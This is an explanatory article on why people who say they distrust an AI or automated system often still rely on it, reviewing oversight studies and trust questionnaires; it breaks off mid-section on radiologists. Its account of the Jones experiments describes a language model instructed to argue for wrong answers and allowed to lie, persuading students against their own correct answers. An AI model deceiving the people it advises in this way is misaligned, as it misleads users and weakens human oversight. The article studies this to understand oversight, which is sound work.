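# The gap between stated distrust and actual reliance in human oversight of AI

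## What do trust, reliance and oversight mean?

Human oversight of AI means that a person watches what an automated system does and can step in when it goes wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists three things that at least one person must do or be able to do: monitor the system, evaluate its decisions, and intervene if necessary. Oversight protects people only if the overseer rejects the outputs that are wrong. Overseers who distrust a system may still fail to do this, because people often say they distrust a system and then follow it anyway.

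Between 2014 and 2019, counsellors in Polish job centres interviewed unemployed people using a 24-item questionnaire, and software scored the answers and assigned each person to one of three profiles. About a third of people were placed in the lowest profile, which shut them out of most job programmes, and they had no right of appeal. Counsellors could change the profile, and about half of them had done so at least once, but the changes came to only 0.58% of all cases, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (2018). Yet according to *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), from the digital-rights publication GISWatch, 44% of job-centre staff told an official evaluation that the tool was useless in their everyday work.

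Those two figures come from different years, and nobody matched them person by person. But if the critics handled 44% of the cases and made every change, they would have changed only about 1.3% of their own cases (0.58/0.44), so the typical critic would have approved nearly everything.

Counsellors rarely changed a profile because they had to type a justification that the ministry could inspect, and the software displayed a reminder that it recorded every change. They also had little time, as 69% of the interviews in 2015 took four minutes or less. But the 0.58% doesn't capture all resistance, because counsellors decided how to put the questions and which answers to tick, so they could steer a score before the software computed it. In a later study of the same job centres, *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found that staff were critical of the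 algorithm but reluctant to override it, and that some worked around it without openly correcting it.

The tool was a scoring system, much simpler than a modern AI model, and calling a tool "useless" is not quite the same as calling it "unreliable". Classifying this case requires more precise terms than "distrust" and "follow".

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. This is the definition that automation researchers cite most often. The agent can be a person or a machine. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving its action uncorrected.

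Lee and See treated trust as part of a sequence, taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. Other factors can affect each step. In Poland, for example, the questionnaire offered 22 reasons why someone might struggle to find work, and homelessness was not among them. A counsellor with a homeless client might therefore believe that the score would be wrong (a belief), expect little good of the tool (an attitude), and intend to change the profile (an intention). The counsellor might then see the queue and the justification form and leave the profile alone, with no change in trust. Lee and See named workload, lack of time, self-confidence and the effort of engaging a system among the factors that come between trust and behaviour, and concluded that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine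 it.

Not everyone uses the words this way. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of experiments in economics, Irlenbusch (2026) uses "trust in AI" to mean reliance under uncertainty and limited control. That is a reasonable choice for an economist, who mostly observes what people do. But under this definition nobody can distrust a system while relying on it, so there can be no gap between distrust and reliance. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) distinguish how trustworthy a system seems, the attitude of trust, and trusting behaviour. They find that some people report trusting a system but do not use it, perhaps because the stakes frighten them, while others call AI untrustworthy but still revise their moral judgements after hearing its advice. The evidence for the second finding is newer and more limited.

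From here on, "distrust" has its everyday meaning, the expectation that a system will fail or mislead. This meaning suits the study of oversight better than Lee and See's, which is trust that falls short of what the system can do. Under their definition, a person who expects a useless system to fail isn't distrustful. They call such a person's trust "well calibrated" because it matches the system's capability. Some researchers treat distrust as an attitude separate from low trust, since a person can expect little from a system without being suspicious of it.

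### How experience feeds back into trust

Trust also changes with use. Lee and See described a loop in which experience with a system shapes trust, trust shapes reliance, and reliance determines what the person can observe next.

An operator who distrusts an automatic pump controller and so runs the pump by hand never sees the controller work well, so the distrust has no reason to fade. A colleague who trusts the controller leaves it on, watches it work and trusts it more. The colleague may also check it less often, so trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. Two people who started with nearly the same opinion can end up at opposite extremes, one using only manual control and the other only automatic.

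How much a sceptic can learn about a system depends on what kind of system it is. A display that highlights possible targets shows its suggestions even to someone who ignores them, but operators cannot see how well the pump controller works until they switch it on. Lee and See suggest that this may be one reason trust does not fully recover after a controller improves.

Trust lags behind performance, too. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation can account for how it changes over time. The simplest equation of that kind is

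dT/dt = (T* − T)/τ

where T is the person's present trust, T* is the level that the system's current performance would support, and τ is a time constant. When a lasting fault appears, T* drops at once and T follows it down, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. After one period of length τ, trust has covered about 63% of the distance. In experiments by Lee and Moray from 1994, a time-series equation accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' patterns of reliance. That is a good fit, but it concerns how reliance moved over time. Whether people with high trust scores rely more than people with low ones is a different matter.

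The loop can correct a mistaken opinion only if people discover the errors. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. People learned to follow the accurate chatbot more than the inaccurate one only if they saw the correct answer after each conversation. An overseer who approves an output without checking it usually doesn't learn the correct answer, and so loses some of the evidence that would have justified rejecting later outputs.

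### Acting on an alarm and staying put without one

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer distinguished two responses to a warning system, "compliance" and "reliance". *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, a later experiment with red and green cues, defines compliance as taking action when the system gives an alarm and reliance as taking no action when it gives none.

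A nurse complies with a patient monitor by going to the bed when it beeps, and relies on it, in Meyer's narrow sense, by staying at the desk because it is silent. A nurse can have reason to do one but not the other. If the monitor gives false alarms, the nurse has good reason to stop complying, but its silence may still be a reliable sign that the patient is fine. If it misses emergencies, the nurse has reason to check on patients even when it is silent, but its beeps may still warrant an urgent response.

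Meyer's distinction grew out of an earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), in which students looked for a visual signal with help from a warning indicator. When the indicator carried no valid information, the students partly adjusted but kept responding to it until the end. It was especially hard to ignore when it was part of the display they had to judge. The paper treated compliance and reliance as two dimensions of trust, but other researchers have since defined both purely as observable behaviour, as *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* does.

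This purely behavioural definition is the useful one for studying the gap because it allows trust to be examined separately. The distinction between alarm and silence matters less outside warning systems, so "reliance" here covers both doing what a system indicates and taking no action when it indicates nothing.

### Relying too much, too little, and well

Whether reliance is good depends on whether the output was right. For example, when a clerk checks the amounts that an AI tool reads off scanned invoices, relying on the tool is good only if it read the amount correctly.

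- Overreliance is accepting an output that is wrong. The tool reads 9,100 as 1,900, and the clerk lets it through.
- Underreliance is rejecting an output that is right. The tool reads 9,100 correctly, and the clerk, suspecting a slip, types in 1,900.
- Appropriate reliance is accepting the right outputs and rejecting the wrong ones, case by case. The clerk corrects the misread invoice and leaves the others alone.

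Lee and See's review uses the older terms "misuse" for relying on automation wrongly and "disuse" for rejecting what it can do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, traces the newer case-by-case standard to a 2023 definition by Schemmer and colleagues, which requires people to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

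This is a demanding standard. If a tool is right about 99 invoices in 100, a clerk who accepts everything will get excellent results but won't catch the one error. Raees and Papangelis count this as merely complying with the system, however accurate the final figures. By the same standard, a high approval rate does not prove overreliance. The Polish counsellors left 99.42% of profiles as the software produced them, but that figure alone doesn't show how many they should have changed. People may also agree with a tool because they would have reached the same answer unaided. This is why 20 of the 22 experiments had people answer on their own before seeing the advice.

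### Taking advice and supervising

In most of these experiments the AI system advises and the person decides, so nothing happens unless the person acts. In supervision, by contrast, the system acts, or its result takes effect, unless somebody stops it. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* were supervising in this sense in 1995. According to Lee and See, they did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

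This difference affects what one can infer from behaviour. Someone using an AI adviser has to act to agree with it, whereas a supervisor agrees by doing nothing. An observer therefore can't tell whether the supervisor checked the output carefully, checked it but was put off by the paperwork of objecting, or never looked at it. All 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review concern advice, and 20 of them used novices, so their results should be applied to professional supervision with some caution.

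The distinction between advising and deciding is also less firm in practice than on paper. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Formally the tool only advised officers, who made the final decision, but EDPS notes that they frequently followed its recommendation. When people rely on recommendations that heavily, EDPS says organisations should treat the system as if it were deciding by itself and set up oversight accordingly. The Polish tool was already closer to deciding than advising, because its profile stood unless a counsellor changed it.

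### Three findings that share a name

Writers on AI use "the gap between trust and reliance" to describe at least three findings, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

One gap between stated distrust and actual reliance, which can be called the population gap, is that many people use tools that the public says it distrusts. Jones and colleagues observe that people increasingly use chatbots to make decisions despite concerns about their reliability, and cite a 2025 paper for the figure of more than 700 million weekly users of ChatGPT alone. This gap doesn't require anyone to be inconsistent, because the people who worry may not be the people who use chatbots, and someone who does both can distrust a chatbot's medical advice but happily let it draft a letter.

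Another finding is a weak correlation between trust scores and reliance. Researchers give people a trust questionnaire, observe how often they follow a system, and find that those with higher scores rely on it little more than the others. Raees and Papangelis conclude from recent evidence that trust scores do not indicate appropriate reliance. A weak correlation suggests that the questionnaire is a poor predictor of reliance, but it can occur without any distrust. Everyone in the study might have trusted the system and followed it to different degrees for unrelated reasons.

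A within-person gap occurs when someone rates a system as poor and still follows it. Only this kind of gap involves distrust and reliance in the same person on the same task, and it is the most directly relevant to an overseer who is supposed to catch errors.

It is also the hardest to document. The Polish figures, combined as above, come close, but they rest on a survey about usefulness and a count that leaves out the quiet workarounds. The experiment by Jones and colleagues comes closer. Students had four conversations in a row with a chatbot that argued for the wrong answer, and they learned the correct answer each time. In a fifth conversation, it still persuaded them to choose its answer 61% of the time. The questions were chosen because the students were unsure of them, and chance alone would have produced about 40%. Afterwards, the students rated their likelihood of following its advice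 in a real situation at 2.5 on a seven-point scale. This evidence still leaves some doubt, because the students gave that rating after they knew how the fifth conversation had turned out. Both numbers are also group averages, so the students who followed the chatbot at the end need not be the ones who rated it lowest.

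## How well do trust questionnaires predict reliance?

The correlation between trust scores and reliance tells us more about individuals than the group averages from Jones and colleagues' experiment do, because it compares people with one another. It runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the people who report the most trust also rely on the system most. In most experiments it is positive but low. It was about .15 on average in older work on automation and .25 in a larger 2026 experiment on AI advice. An employer who gave overseers a trust questionnaire would therefore learn little about which of them will follow an AI system most.

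### What people rate on a trust questionnaire

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, reviewed 30 measures of trust and found that one questionnaire dominates among those with a named source. This is the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It consists of 12 statements about a system, and people mark their agreement with each from 1 to 7. The statements include:

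- "The system is reliable."
- "The system has integrity."
- "I can trust the system."
- "I am wary of the system."
- "The system's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome."

The last two express distrust. To get a single score, researchers reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 7 for wariness counts as a 1, and then combine all 12 ratings. Researchers can also score trust and distrust separately.

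The Human-Computer Trust scale (Madsen and Gregor, 2000) measures trust in computer systems that help people make decisions. Its 25 statements cover five topics: whether the person understands the system, its technical competence, its reliability, the person's attachment to it, and the person's faith in it. The statements about reliability include "The system performs reliably" and "The system always provides the advice I require to make my decision." Kohn and colleagues found that the most common method was a scale the researchers had made up themselves, often a single question about how much the person trusts the system.

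These items all concern the system's qualities or the person's feelings about it. Someone can answer them all honestly without having decided what to do when an output looks doubtful.

Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a George Mason University collection of scales for research on people and robots, point out that the developers of the popular Jian checklist tested single words but published full statements, without reporting how they got from one to the other. The reviewers also note that the developers didn't report testing the checklist's validity, meaning whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, have since run two studies across a range of AI applications and concluded that the checklist is a valid and reliable measure of trust in AI. This is good evidence that people with high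 scores have high trust in AI, but it leaves open whether they also rely on it heavily.

### The older experiments

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected experiments that recorded both people's trust ratings and their actual reliance, which Patton calls dependence. The correlations between the two ranged from −.23 to .71, with a mean of .15. The square of a correlation is the share of variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so at the mean correlation, trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in reliance.

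Patton counted 14 articles on trust and dependence, but the 25 correlations behind the mean come from only 10 of them. Several of these correlations come from the same people measured in different ways. Weighting each correlation by its number of participants gives a mean of about .16, so the result doesn't depend on how one averages. The mean may be slightly too high because one article reported the value of a significant correlation (.31) but not that of a non-significant one.

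Individual results vary widely. The .71 came from an experiment by Muir and Moray with six people, and another correlation from the same article, also with six people, was −.16. In the largest experiment, with 360 people, the correlation was .30 when the automation did less of the task and .09 when it did more. If that pattern held generally, trust scores would be least useful for the most automated systems, but the difference comes from a single article.

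The journal version of this review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), also concluded that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. In a separate analysis of experiments that varied how often the automation was right, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as much as it raised reliance. If an upgrade raised trust ratings by 20 points out of 100, for example, one would expect reliance to rise by only about 10 points. A manager who used the ratings to estimate how much staff behaviour had changed would therefore overestimate it.

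Trust ratings may also fall further than reliance when a system makes errors. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) describes an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people saw an AI adviser make errors, and their reliance fell less than their trust ratings did. This mismatch is more worrying for oversight than the reverse, because people would report losing trust in the system while still accepting much of its output. The evidence is thin, because the review covered only six studies and few of them measured behaviour after an error.

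Reliance seldom matches a system's actual reliability either. People use an aid more when it is right 80% of the time than when it is right 60% of the time, but usually still less than its record would justify. Patton attributes this to users underestimating how reliable the automation is, citing a 2001 study by Wiegmann and colleagues among other evidence. Underestimation alone wouldn't create a gap between trust and reliance, since someone who underestimates an aid should both rate it too low and use it too little.

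### Newer experiments with AI advice and with pilots

Most of the experiments in Patton's average used alarms, pumps and other conventional automation. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) tested AI advice on a decision about people. Its 298 participants were asked to imagine working in a university's student support office and were shown the records of 15 students, with grades, exams passed, family background and debts. They had to decide whether each student would graduate or drop out, with the help of an AI prediction. The "AI" was a simulation that gave the right answer for 11 of the 15.

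About half of the participants saw the prediction right away. The others gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the prediction. Nobody learned during the task whether an answer was correct. At the end, everyone filled in a shortened Human-Computer Trust scale.

The average trust score was 3.22 out of 5, slightly above neutral. Participants agreed with the AI in 73% of cases. Those who had answered first switched to the AI's answer in 35% of the cases where they had disagreed with it. Trust had a correlation of .25 with both the agreement rate (95% confidence interval .14 to .35) and the switch rate (.09 to .39).

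Trust and reliance were also affected by different factors. People who knew little about university life reported less trust in the AI but relied on it just as much. Answering first increased overreliance, raising the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by a factor of about 1.6, but had no overall effect on trust. Among participants who saw no explanations, those who answered first reported slightly less trust (3.20 versus 3.25). Anyone comparing the two procedures by questionnaire alone would have missed the increase in overreliance. The effect needs more testing, since it was measured on four wrong predictions in a task with nothing at stake, and an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found that answering first reduced overreliance.

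Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, studied people with more relevant experience. Seventeen US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours, used a simulator to track a target, manage resources, monitor systems and handle communications at once. They could hand any of these tasks to automation on their own initiative. The simulator also prompted them to do so when their performance dropped. Ranes and colleagues call accepting a prompt "compliance".

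Before they started, the aviators filled in a six-item questionnaire on their general tendency to trust automation, and after each of four five-minute trials they filled in the Jian checklist. Neither score predicted how long they left the automation on, whether they turned it on unprompted, or whether they accepted a prompt. The task and the workload were better predictors. Aviators handed over resource management in 59 of 68 opportunities but communications in 25 of 68. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they felt busier, with workload ratings averaging 20.8 when they accepted and 15.9 when they didn't.

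The workload result is plausible, because a busy person has good reason to accept help from a system of doubtful quality. The failure to find a link with trust is harder to interpret. In a sample of 17, a simple correlation has to reach about .48 to be statistically significant, and a true correlation of .25 would produce a significant result only about one time in six. The aviators' results are therefore compatible both with those of Spillner and colleagues and with no relationship between trust and reliance.

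The highest correlation among the newer experiments comes from fact-checking. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people eight claims, each with a language model's verdict, a certainty score and two documents that the model had used. Half of the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants chose either to use the AI's prediction or to do more research. They used 73% of the correct predictions and 36% of the wrong ones. Trust, which they reported afterwards, correlated at .425 with how often they used the predictions, which corresponds to 18% of the variation. (Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis from July 2026, reprints this experiment, so the .425 there is the same finding.)

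The paper also gives negative correlations between trust and use of the AI for its three groups (−.35, −.17 and −.35). These can't be right if the overall correlation is .425, since the groups hardly differed in trust or reliance. Their average is −.29, exactly the correlation Warren and colleagues report between trust and consulting the documents, so the three figures probably belong to that analysis.

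The link between trust and checking matters for oversight. People who trusted the model less were more likely to base their decisions on the documents, and one participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Patton found something similar in older eye-tracking experiments, where the average correlation between trust and watching the automation was −.31, though this comes from two experiments with 41 people in total. Distrust may lead people to check more even when it has little effect on how often they end up following the system.

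Warren and colleagues may have found a stronger link than Spillner and colleagues partly because "do more research" was an easy option to choose. A person could choose it on a vague suspicion without working out the right answer, whereas participants judging students had to make their own prediction. Many real overseers are in a position closer to that of the participants judging students, because they have to replace any output they reject. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with a conversational AI system, trust in the system's competence also predicted reliance only weakly, with a standardised coefficient of .21.

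### What a correlation of .25 looks like

Suppose an employer gives 200 overseers a trust questionnaire and splits them at the median score into a less trusting 100 and a more trusting 100. If trust predicted reliance perfectly, none of the less trusting 100 would be in the upper half for reliance. If trust and reliance were unrelated, 50 would be. With a correlation of .25, the number is 42.

This calculation assumes that the two scores are bivariate normal, meaning roughly that each follows a bell curve and that a plot of one against the other forms an oval cloud of points. The share of people below the median on trust who are above the median on reliance is then

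1/2 − arcsin(r)/π

The formula has a geometric explanation. If the plot is rescaled so that the oval becomes a circle, the two medians are lines through its centre, and people with low trust and high reliance fall in a wedge between them. For r = .25, the wedge has an angle of 75.5 degrees. The low-trust half of the circle covers 180 degrees, and people are spread evenly in all directions, so the wedge contains 75.5/180, or 42%, of the people with low trust.

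| Correlation | Where it comes from | Low-trust people in the upper half for reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No relationship | 50% |
| .15 | Patton, mean of older experiments | 45% |
| .25 | Spillner and colleagues | 42% |
| .425 | Warren and colleagues | 36% |
| .70 | Hypothetical strong link | 25% |

The effect looks just as small when expressed as how often people agree with the AI. In Spillner and colleagues' data, a person whose trust was one standard deviation below average would agree about three percentage points less often than the average participant, a difference of about half a student out of 15.

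The average trust score was slightly above neutral, so participants below the median didn't necessarily distrust the system. But the same straight line can be extended to someone whose answers averaged 2 out of 5, which amounts to disagreeing that the system is competent and reliable. It predicts that this person would still agree with the AI in about 67% of cases, compared with 73% for the average participant. Some of that agreement would come from reaching the same answer independently, but when the person first disagreed with the AI, they would still switch to its answer about a fifth of the time.

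### Could poor measurement hide a stronger link?

A defender of questionnaires could reply that trust does drive reliance and that researchers measure both of them badly. Random noise in either measure does lower a correlation. Psychologists call the share of variation in a score that reflects real differences between people its reliability (a different thing from the reliability of a machine), and the standard formula is

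observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of trust score × reliability of reliance measure)

If the questionnaire has a reliability of .8 and the behavioural measure has a reliability of .5, an observed correlation of .25 implies a true correlation of about .40 (.25/√(.8 × .5)). In that case, 37% of the less trusting people would be in the upper half for reliance, instead of 42%.

The reliability of .5 is an assumption, but Spillner and colleagues' figures allow a rough check. Participants who answered first must have disagreed with the AI in about six of the 15 cases. If they had all had the same tendency to switch, chance alone would have given their switch rates a standard deviation of about .19. The actual figure was .26. Comparing the squares of these numbers suggests that a little under half of the variation reflected real differences between participants, so .5 is about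 right for the switch rate. The agreement rate looks much less reliable. Its observed standard deviation was .125, and chance alone could produce .11, so its reliability might be as low as .17. Its true correlation with trust could then be nearly .7.

The defender is right that noise can weaken a correlation, so .25 should not be read as the strength of the psychological link between trust and reliance. But if noise were the main problem, trust should have correlated more strongly with the switch rate, the less noisy measure, than with the agreement rate. The two correlations were the same. The confidence intervals are too wide to settle the question, but a true correlation of around .4 fits both results reasonably well.

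An employer can use only part of that correction. It is fair to correct for noise in a short behavioural test, because the employer cares about how an overseer behaves over months, but not for noise in the questionnaire, because the employer has only the noisy scores. Correcting for the behavioural measure alone gives a correlation of .25/√.5, or about .35.

Correlations also shrink when people differ little in how much they trust the system. Everyone in Spillner and colleagues' experiment used the same AI with the same accuracy, so nobody had grounds to trust it much more than anyone else did. If the spread of trust had been twice as wide and the underlying relationship the same, the correlation would have been about .46. The aviators' automation was right either 70% or 90% of the time, and they used it about equally at both levels. A narrow range is a good reason not to conclude that trust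 is unimportant in general. But the questionnaire is still a poor way to tell overseers apart, because colleagues who supervise the same system also have little reason to differ in trust.

Small samples can't explain the low average correlation, because they produce correlations that are too high as well as too low. They do make individual results erratic, as with Muir and Moray's six participants, where the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of .71 runs from about −.24 to .97. But the experiments with 298 and 360 people also found modest correlations.

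Ajzen and Fishbein, the psychologists from whom Lee and See took their sequence of beliefs, attitudes and behaviour, explained weak links like this differently. An attitude predicts an act best when both concern the same action, towards the same object, in the same circumstances. General concern for the environment, for example, is a poor predictor of whether someone will recycle a particular bottle, and their attitude to recycling bottles is a better one. The aviators' checklist gave one score for automation that did four different jobs. The aviators handed over one of those jobs 87% of the time and another 37% of the time, so no single score could predict both.

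The results partly support this explanation. Warren and colleagues used a questionnaire that covered intentions as well as beliefs, and found the highest correlation. But Spillner and colleagues asked about one tool that did one job, and found a correlation of only .25. Greater precision can also help only up to a point, because a question specific enough to predict behaviour very well, such as whether the person would accept this particular output, is hardly a measure of trust any more.

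The checklist's wording may also contribute to the weak link with reliance. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, by Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, found that the original Jian checklist skews answers towards positive ratings. If everyone's score rises by the same amount, the correlation with reliance doesn't change, so this bias explains little of the weak link unless it bunches scores at the top of the scale. It matters more when counting how many people distrust a system, because the checklist would miss some of them.

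A more serious possibility is that trust and distrust are separate attitudes, and that combining them loses information. An overseer who gives a 6 to both "The system is reliable" and "I am wary of the system" averages 4, because the wariness rating is reversed to a 2. A colleague with no opinion, who answers 4 to both, gets the same score. The two might well behave differently, since the wary overseer could accept most outputs but check them closely. Ranes and colleagues used the combined score, so their results can't show whether distrust on its own would have predicted what the aviators did.

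One measurement problem may instead push the correlation up. Spillner and colleagues and Warren and colleagues asked about trust after the task, when people already knew how often they had followed the AI. Someone who has just accepted 12 of its 15 answers may conclude that they must trust it. Patton mentions a similar suggestion by Sheridan in 1989, that people come to trust what they depend on because they want to. If that happens, part of the .25 correlation arises because reliance influences trust, and a questionnaire given beforehand would predict behaviour less well. The aviators filled in one questionnaire beforehand, and it predicted nothing, but with 17 people that is weak support.

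### Trust and reliance over time in one person

The best evidence for a close link between stated trust and reliance comes from following the same person over time. For example, Lee and Moray's 1994 time-series equation fitted operators' changing reliance well. In their 1992 experiment, however, the correlations across 18 people were slightly negative, between −.17 and −.23.

These findings are compatible. One operator might rate a pump controller 3 out of 10 but use it 70% of the time because running the pump by hand is tedious. Another might rate it 7 but use it 30% of the time because they enjoy manual control. If both raise their ratings by one point and their use by 10 percentage points after an improvement, trust and reliance rise together in each operator, but the operator who trusts the controller less still uses it far more.

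In experiments that change a system's accuracy, trust and reliance generally rise and fall with it. Patton cites three studies in which trust mediated this effect, meaning that changes in trust statistically accounted for at least part of the effect of accuracy on reliance. So trust seems to influence what people do, alongside habit, workload and confidence in their own ability. Habit can also explain part of a time-series equation's good fit, because someone who was running the pump automatically a minute ago probably still is.

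*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) tested directly for a link between trust ratings and reliance and did not find one. Eighty participants each judged 300 times whether a pattern contained more blue or more orange squares. After each answer, an automated aid gave its own, and the participant could switch. For half of the participants, the aid's accuracy rose in steps from 50% to 100%, and for the others it fell from 100% to 50%. Every ten trials, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I can trust the automated detection system".

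Reliance moved in the expected directions. The switch rate rose by about two percentage points per block of 50 trials when the aid was improving and fell by about three when it was declining. The difference between these trends was significant, though neither was clearly significant alone. Trust stayed flat in both groups. Participants may not have noticed the aid changing, since Holland and colleagues suspect that participants lacked the feedback to judge even their own performance.

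The participants' behaviour could still follow the aid's accuracy without any change in their opinion of it. When an accurate aid disagrees with someone, that person is usually wrong, and people tend to be less sure of wrong answers and so more willing to change them. A bad aid more often disagrees with right answers, which people keep. If so, the participants were responding to their own doubts about each pattern, and the researchers could not have detected this by asking about the aid, however often they asked.

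## Do people follow systems they have rated as poor?

People do sometimes follow a system they have rated as poor, but experiments rarely show this for individual participants. To show it, researchers need a system bad enough to get low ratings and a record of what the people who gave those ratings did with its output, not just a weak correlation between trust and reliance.

### A chatbot with a bad record

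The students who kept following an always-wrong chatbot were in the first of four experiments by Jones and colleagues. In all four, participants first answered 30 two-choice questions and rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. Intuition is a poor guide to these questions. One is which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that speeds up (the answer is forwards). Participants in Experiment 1 got only 49% of the questions right.

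They then had five conversations with "an advisor", each lasting up to five minutes and covering one question they had answered. In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for a particular answer and was allowed to lie. Participants knew it might not always be correct. After each conversation, they answered the question again.

The first four conversations established the assistant's track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the correct answer in all four, in two, or in none. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. This table shows the share of participants who then switched to the assistant's answer.

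| Experiment | Correct answers shown? | Average confidence beforehand | Always right | Half right | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | – |

The 61% in Experiment 1 is 22 of 36 people, so it is imprecise (95% confidence interval about 45% to 75%), but it is significantly above chance. The bad record did reduce the assistant's influence. When the assistant disagreed with participants, 56% switched to its answer in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. The figure probably rose again in the fifth because participants had little confidence in their own answer to that conversation's question.

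Not all of the 22 were overrelying, because in the fifth conversation the assistant argued for the correct answer about half the time. But participants couldn't know that beforehand, and anyone who expected it to be wrong again could simply have kept their own answer.

Asked how likely they would be to follow the assistant's advice, participants gave the always-right assistant an average of 4.1 out of 7, the half-right one 3.9, and the never-right one 2.5. They had also noticed the errors, giving the never-right assistant an average of 5.6 out of 7 for how often it had said something incorrect.

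They were much worse at working out why the system was wrong. They thought it was about equally likely to have made honest errors (5.7) or to have been told to argue for wrong answers (5.9). An overseer would want to know which, because a system that makes mistakes calls for a different response than one that is working against its users.

### When people saw no correct answers, and when they were sure of their own

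Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who never learned the correct answers. This time, the assistant's record made no difference in the last conversation, where 88% to 90% of each group switched.

In the first four conversations, when the assistant disagreed with these students, they switched to its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was never right. So they rejected many of the false answers, but they were no more suspicious of the never-right assistant in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. If overseers behave the same way, one who rejects a few bad outputs won't necessarily examine the next one more carefully.

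Experiment 2 is weaker evidence of a gap between distrust and reliance than it may seem. Students gave the assistant that was never right 3.9 for how likely they were to follow its advice, almost the midpoint of the scale. Most of them hadn't realized how bad it was, so their high reliance shows that they missed its errors more than that they relied on it despite distrusting it.

Experiment 3 is the best test of feedback, because it randomly assigned 420 students to see the correct answers or not. In the last conversation, the assistant always argued for the wrong answer to the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so every switch was overreliance. Among students who saw the correct answers, 67% switched to the wrong answer if the assistant had always been right before, compared with 21% if it had never been right. Without feedback, the figures were 38%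 and 48%, which did not differ significantly.

The 21% was not reliably above chance (p = .067), but chance in this experiment was only about 3%, and the group was small enough that a real effect could have missed significance. Roughly one student in five still gave up a correct answer to agree with an assistant they had seen fail four times in a row. Even so, feedback combined with confidence in one's own answer clearly offers much more protection than feedback alone.

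Some students in Experiment 3 saw only one-line hints that each named an answer, with no conversation. After four bad hints with feedback, just 6% followed the fifth. Across all groups, 42% switched after a conversation and 17% after a hint. An assistant that can argue for its answers therefore seems to keep more influence than its accuracy justifies, though both kinds of advice lost influence when people learned that the advice was wrong.

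In Experiment 4, 263 adults recruited online took advice from GPT-5 or from another participant, and were always shown the correct answers. Here the ratings were a reasonable guide to reliance. The AI that was always right was rated 5.4 and persuaded 90% of people in the last conversation, while the AI that was right half the time was rated 4.0 and persuaded 55%. Human advisors who were always right were rated 4.3 and persuaded 51%, and those who were right half the time were rated 3.8 and persuaded 45%.

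Jones and colleagues conclude that ratings mostly matched reliance, and that when the two differed, ratings were usually more sensitive to the quality of the advice. In Holland and colleagues' experiment, reliance was more sensitive, so neither measure is always better at showing what people have noticed.

The experiments have several limits as evidence about distrust. Participants rated the assistant last, so those who had followed it and then seen that it was wrong may have rated it lower as a result. The 2.5 rating may therefore exaggerate how much people distrusted the assistant when they decided. Participants earned no money for correct answers, so they had little to lose by following the assistant. The first three experiments used undergraduates at one US university, and all the conversations took place in a single session.

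In the first three experiments, students who reported more training in physics, logic or probability were more accurate on their own but no better at resisting the assistant. Students who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

### Radiologists and the AI label

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician diagnosed eight chest X-rays, each with a short description of the patient and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all of the suggestions, but some physicians read that they came from an AI system and others read that they came from an experienced radiologist. Every physician received six correct suggestions and two wrong ones.

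The physicians rated the quality of the advice in each case, alongside their diagnosis. This is better than a survey at the end because each rating and diagnosis concern the same piece of advice.

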